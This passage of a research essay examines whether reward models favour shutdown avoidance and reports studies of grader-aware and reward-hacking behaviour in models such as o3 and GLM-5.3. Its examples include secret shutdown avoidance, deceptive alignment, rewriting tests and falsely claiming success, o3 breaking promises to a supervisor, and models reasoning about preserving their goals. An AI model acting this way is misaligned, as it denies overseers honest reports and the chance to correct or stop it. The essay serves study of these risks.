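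The choice of measure over weights therefore matters exactly when the data leave the question open. In those cases, the result depends on the training procedure, which neither a uniform choice of direction nor a count of permutations describes. Feature scale, which mattered so much in the earlier example with truth, belief and style, could also determine how a reward model scores shutdown if its training data contain no comparisons that bear on shutdown.

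### Dreamland and permuted values

Thorstad's Dreamland is a network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose we add to the first case a Dreamland of a million sheep-counting states, all with the same features as shutdown. If we permute unrestricted rewards, shutdown or a sheep-counting state is best in 99.99% of the permutations, compared with 1% for shutdown before. In the linear class, shutdown or a sheep-counting state is best for 25% of directions, the same share as for shutdown before.

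This fits the reply that an agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally. But adding more ways to survive doesn't strengthen the case for survival either, since another million outcomes in the unit square wouldn't change the 25%.

Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by permuting its values. In one example, an agent values eight states at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), where the first state is shutdown. Swapping the 3 with another value may make the agent avoid shutdown, but the actual agent acts on the values it has. The permutations would matter only if slightly different training could easily have produced them, and the theorems don't model training.

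Thorstad compares this with a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values gives someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping is best in only a quarter of the 24 permutations, but adding possible crimes doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

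Linear features remove only part of this difficulty. Suppose the four values come from a single feature for harm, multiplied by a weight. The least harmful act is best if the weight is negative, and the most harmful is best if it is positive, however many crimes we add. Crime is then best in half the cases instead of three-quarters, which is no more believable as an estimate of how many people turn to crime. Swapping SARM's weight on ethical considerations with its weight on harmful actions also gives a member of its linear class, but a developer would be unlikely to get it from ordinary safety data.

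The objection is weaker for two features that always occur together in the training data. A small change in the training procedure could shift weight from one to the other, so permuting their weights is a reasonable way to represent our uncertainty. This doesn't justify permuting all 4,096 weights, because preference data constrain many combinations of them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) similarly argues that when an agent has several goals, survival may help with one and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences. We need to know the agent's goals and how much weight each has to conclude that it will resist shutdown.

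For example, suppose the features measure progress on a task and compliance with the operator. Continuing has the features (1, 0), and shutdown has the features (0, 1). Shutdown is best whenever the weight on compliance exceeds the weight on progress, which is true for half of all directions of the weight vector. If training reliably gives compliance the larger weight, shutdown is always best.

### What remains true without permutations

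In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we can predict about an agent when we know almost nothing about its goals. Tarsney assumes that every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as its permutations, that no range of utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. A distribution over a linear reward class with more than d + 1 outcomes can't satisfy these assumptions, because some permutations of its utility functions lie outside the class, and so do most utility functions.

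Two of Tarsney's results still hold because they don't depend on permutations. If one choice leaves open every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, and more, it is at least as good under every reward function. If it also extends the range of available distributions in every direction, it is strictly better under every non-constant reward function. So if an agent can continue now and still shut down later without losing reward, continuing is at least as good as shutting down now, whatever the weights.

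These results are robust but cover few real decisions. As Tarsney points out, most choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither set of options contains the other. A result that compares different sets of outcomes by relabelling them does need permutation symmetry.

Even with that symmetry, no measure of power can rank every pair of situations. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. If it likes only one outcome, it does better with the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option more agents prefer therefore depends on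 how many agents of each type there are.

Tarsney expects power-seeking arguments to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This also applies to linear rewards, since such an agent could obtain nearly the best feature vector for any weights. We can predict much less about an agent that faces competitors and high costs.

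### Implications for the three views

Whether most linear rewards favour avoiding shutdown depends on both the features and the measure over weights. The three views of what reward models track imply different features and therefore different answers.

If features track the state of the world, the theorems can apply strongly. Suppose seven features measure things only a running agent can increase, such as completed tasks or available funds, and shutdown leaves all of them at zero. Shutdown is then best for 1 in 128 weight directions. But a world-state feature could also measure whether the operators remain in control. If this feature has a weight of 1 and the other seven have weights of 0.1 each, an agent that shuts down receives a reward of 1, while one that resists and maximises everything else receives 0.7. So if features track the world, it is meaningful to ask whether a reward model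 favours power-seeking, but the answer depends on the features and their weights.

On the text view, most reward functions favour neither accepting nor refusing shutdown. Both kinds of response can be long or short, polite or blunt, confident or hedged. If every combination of these features can occur in both, the best acceptance and the best refusal have the same score whatever the weights. The choice then depends on which response the starting model was more likely to give. A tendency could still arise by accident. For example, a penalty on length would favour accepting if good explanations for refusing were always longer than acceptances.

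On the approval view, the answer depends on what evaluators notice. Suppose one feature is their approval of the agent's conduct and the other is their approval of the work it delivers. Complying with shutdown has the features (1, 0), because the work remains unfinished. Openly refusing and finishing the work has (0, 1). Secretly avoiding shutdown and finishing the work has (1, 1) if the evaluators don't find out.

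Preference training should give both features positive weights, which makes secret avoidance always the best option. If evaluators would detect the avoidance and disapprove, its features become (0, 1), and complying is best whenever conduct has the larger weight. Counting all weight directions would miss this difference, because many of them penalise things evaluators approve of.

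## Whether the trained system adopts what the reward model scores

We can predict a policy's behaviour from facts about its reward function only if the policy learns to pursue something like the reward. It may instead learn habits or goals that happened to earn reward in training, and keep following them when they no longer do. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key. In training, boxes outnumbered keys, so every key the agent collected let it open another box. When testers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. We could not have predicted this by counting reward weights, because the reward gave no weight to keys.

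### Reward as an update to the policy

In REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, each sampled response y changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = η (R(x, y) − c) ∇ log π(y|x)

where η is the step size, c is a baseline such as the average reward, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely. If the average reward is 1.5, a response that scores 2.0 becomes more likely and one that scores 1.0 becomes less likely. Proximal policy optimisation works similarly but limits how far each step can go. The reward is only a multiplier in this formula. The policy doesn't receive it as an input, and nothing in the update requires the policy to represent it.

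In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that trained agents probably won't value reward for its own sake. The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot gets better at recognising rubbish and more inclined to pick it up. If it later learns that the button causes these changes, it still has no reason to press it, because its training never encouraged decisions aimed at the button. It even has a reason not to press it, since doing so would train it to press the button instead of clearing rubbish.

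Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, then corrected this. In general, policy gradients only make certain actions more likely in certain situations, and different lines of reasoning could lead to the same action.

One objection is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who try to maximise it. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. The selection argument is therefore inconclusive, but this doesn't make a reward optimiser less likely than an agent that seeks red objects.

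Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the best policy, but they assume the agent explores enough. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty has the same limitation. If the starting model gives a certain kind of response once in a million attempts, and training samples 100,000 responses, that kind of response has only about a 10% chance of ever appearing and earning a reward, unless other updates make it more common.

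In 2023 Turner restricted the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which learn from sampled rewards without building a separate model of the environment. A critic objected that even these methods could produce a network that plans internally to maximise reward. The essay also did not analyse pretraining. Unlike a robot trained from scratch, a language model has a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since conceded that this makes reward optimisation more likely than the essay suggested, because training can strengthen the model's existing reasoning about reward.

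Turner still doesn't expect models to start valuing reward spontaneously, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. On this view, most of what people call reward hacking doesn't show that a model values reward. For example, a model that hard-codes the answers to a set of tests is exploiting a badly specified task.

### The policy's own features

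In May 2023 Turner added a note to the 2022 analysis of feature-based rewards, calling the analysis "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner still considered the technical claims correct, but thought the analysis confused reward with utility and so treated a training signal as the policy's goal. Turner now thinks the theorems apply, at most, to the goals an agent uses in its own planning.

Suppose a policy predicts the outcome o of each plan and chooses the plan with the highest value of

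u·ψ(o)

where ψ lists the features the policy uses to represent outcomes and u gives the value it places on each. A power-seeking count would then have to cover u and ψ instead of the reward model's w and h. If both networks start from the same pretrained model, ψ and h may have a lot in common. But u need not resemble w, even if the reward model is perfect.

Suppose a coding agent earns reward for fixing bugs, and in every training episode, fixing the bug also passes the tests and satisfies the evaluator. One policy values only fixing bugs, another only passing tests, and a third only satisfying the evaluator. They behave identically in training, so they earn the same reward. After training, they face a bug with a faulty test and an evaluator who reads only the final report.

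| Plan | Bug fixed | Tests pass | Evaluator satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug and report that a test still fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the test and admit it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing and claim success | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each policy now chooses a different plan. Preference data can fail to determine the reward weights w, as earlier examples showed, and here the reward also fails to determine the policy's weights u. We can therefore infer little about u from a measure over w unless we also know how training generalises.

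Some policies may have no u. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much existing model-free policies plan towards goals of their own, but they expect such planning to become more common because it uses limited data efficiently. They also cite a 2023 extension of the power-seeking theorems to agents that learn such goals.

A system can seek power even if reward isn't its goal. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, remarks that the rubbish-clearing robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

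### Steering without a shared goal

Reward can strongly influence a policy's behaviour without becoming its goal. If training with most settings of the reward weights produces policies that avoid shutdown, as the retargeting result allows, it doesn't matter to the operator whether those policies have reward as their goal.

The clearest case is best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates n responses and uses the one with the highest score. An ordinary program compares the scores, so the selected response has the highest score of the n candidates whatever the language model has learned. Reversing the sign of w makes the same program choose the candidate that previously scored lowest.

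Suppose the starting model refuses shutdown in 1 in 1,000 responses, and the reward model scores every refusal either 1 point higher or 1 point lower than every acceptance. The table shows how often the resulting system refuses. The last row uses the formula for the best policy with a penalty strength β of 0.1.

| Method | Refusals score higher | Refusals score lower |
|---|---|---|
| One response, no selection | 0.1% | 0.1% |
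| Best of 16 | 1.6% | almost never |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | almost never |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 96% | almost never |

A fact about the reward class therefore applies directly to best-of-n, but only among the candidates the model generates. If none of them is a refusal, best-of-n can't select one. If no two responses have the same score, the drift from the original model depends only on n. The average log-ratio of the chosen response's new probability to its old one, which is what the training penalty measures, equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. Best-of-n also scores each response separately, so it favours gaining power only when the features of a single response reflect the power it would bring.

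Reinforcement learning changes the model, and the changes can extend beyond the behaviour that earned the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure one such change. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, a grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as users or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies then tend to write code in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

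They applied this to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by tests. Both models had learned to edit the test files. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The supposed preference was for a way of writing loops, which is unrelated to editing tests, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Results on other tasks were mostly in the same direction, but were uncertain for Kimi K2.5 on one task.

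Højmark and colleagues also cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which showed that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can lead to misaligned behaviour in other settings. Changing the training prompts to narrow the gap between what the developer asks for and what the grader rewards can partly prevent this. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether the model treats the rewarded behaviour as something its developers didn't want, which the reward function alone doesn't determine.

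### From approval to an interest in the evaluator

A policy can exploit an evaluator without representing one. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that people trained to grab a ball by judging videos of its attempts. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. The policy could learn to do this without representing the people who judged the videos.

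Ngo and colleagues argue that more capable policies may end up with the goal of being as convincing as possible. Where evaluators hold false beliefs, convincing answers get more reward than true ones. A policy with situational awareness, meaning that it can use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, can predict which claims evaluators will believe and which misbehaviour they will miss. Penalising the misbehaviour they do catch favours subtler versions. Training thus repeatedly rewards the policy for predicting evaluators' reactions.

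The argument assumes that policies are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. If a reward reproduces labellers' mistakes, a goal of convincing labellers fits it better than a goal of telling the truth. But a policy might instead learn a simpler goal, or one closer to what the pretrained model already does, even if that goal fits the reward slightly worse.

An approval goal must also extend beyond the training task before it gives the policy a reason to influence its evaluators. Ngo and colleagues compare this with people, who evolved to seek approval from those around them but now seek it from millions of strangers on social media. A policy with this broader goal would gain from controlling what evaluators see, changing what they believe, or preventing them from replacing it. These actions could be useful even in situations that no reward model scored.

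Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a similar progression in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Policies first exaggerate surface features such as length, and later exploit a judge's biases or tamper with tests and logs. They hypothesise that this results from compressing complex human values into simple scores and then optimising hard against those scores.

A policy could also seek approval as a means to an unrelated end. Suppose its own goal gives it 1 point for each episode in which it takes action A, while the reward favours action B. Training lasts 10 episodes and deployment lasts 1,000. If the policy takes A from the start and training changes its goal after three episodes, it gets 3 points. If it takes B throughout training, keeps its goal and then takes A in deployment, it gets 1,000. Ngo and colleagues call this second strategy deceptive alignment. It requires a long-term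 goal, because a policy that considers only the current episode would take A immediately and training would correct it. It also requires an understanding of training, but it can work with any reward, so the features of the reward model barely matter.

### Short episodes, drift penalties and fixed scores

In standard RLHF, the episode ends when the response does, so training never directly rewards influencing an evaluator's future opinions. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a chatbot trained on single responses would learn to seek influence over its evaluators. Ngo and colleagues reply that what a policy learns may apply over longer periods than its training did. InstructGPT was trained mainly on English instructions, yet it also followed instructions in French. A general goal such as following instructions might also be simpler to represent than one with a time limit. When agents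 are trained on long tasks, training can directly reward seeking influence, because influence gained early in an episode can increase reward later in that episode.

The drift penalty discourages behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, but a weak penalty does little to prevent that behaviour if it scores even modestly higher. The penalty also measures only changes in the probabilities of texts, so a policy that gives the same honest answers as before, but now gives them because it expects approval, receives no penalty. The difference would appear only in situations where honesty and approval conflict.

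Another reply is that the reward model is a fixed function of the transcript, and the people whose choices trained it don't read the policy's responses. The policy can earn reward by writing text that would persuade them, but not by actually persuading them. This weakens the argument that an approval feature in the reward model would give the policy an interest in real evaluators. The reply is weaker when developers collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the policy's text then affects people whose judgements shape the next reward model.

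Ngo and colleagues note that tampering with the reward mechanism could earn a high reward under any reward function. This requires that the policy be able to reach the mechanism. A sandboxed agent can't edit a score that another computer calculates from its transcript, but it may be able to alter the tests and logs in the transcript.

### Models that reason about graders

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used their method to test four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during one run of reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model became more likely during the run to follow the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, how often the model sided with each authority changed comparatively little.

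Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
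| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The percentages show how often the model broke its promise. By the end of this run, its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and it often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. This counts against a strong reading of Turner's 2022 essay, in which policies learn about their tasks and ignore the source of reward. But it doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats approval as an end or a means.

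The paper lists several other limitations. The evidence of an increase over training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, it usually identified that authority, but for the model trained to please users, it ranked the grader slightly above users on three of four evaluations. The documents also described an automatic code grader rather than a reward model trained on preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about approval features in reward heads.

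Reasoning about graders became more common during the same run. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the share of responses on alignment evaluations in which the model explicitly recognized an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment tasks. Broader reasoning about rewards and oversight also increased on ordinary capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this increase, which also occurred on a task where reasoning length stayed about the same.

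This reasoning didn't always change what the model did. In a test where it could lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. OpenAI also found that the model's written reasoning didn't directly reveal why it acted badly. Turner points out that a sentence about getting a high reward might be loose language for doing well or a pattern learned from texts about AI. It might also mean that the model values reward as a step towards another goal, or for its own sake.

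A model that writes less about graders or oversight hasn't necessarily improved. In a test about falsifying logs, the share of responses with such reasoning fell from 54.9% at the end of the run to 2.7% in the released o3, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for the intended reasons or still has other reasons and only stopped writing them down.

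Evidence from inside models partly avoids this problem. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, though it could do so without being a goal.

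*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally looked beyond the current score and considered how its actions might affect later models. For example, it reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely in future. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing standard behavioural tests at Apollo Research. They hadn't tried to elicit it, and the tests didn't mention training. Their best guess is that it developed from reasoning about graders and reward during reinforcement learning.

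This resembles both Turner's robot, which leaves the button alone to keep its values, and the deceptively aligned policy, which earns reward for the same purpose. GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve misaligned goals. If a model consistently acted on such reasoning, its reward in training would be weak evidence of its goals, because models with very different goals could earn the same reward to keep them.
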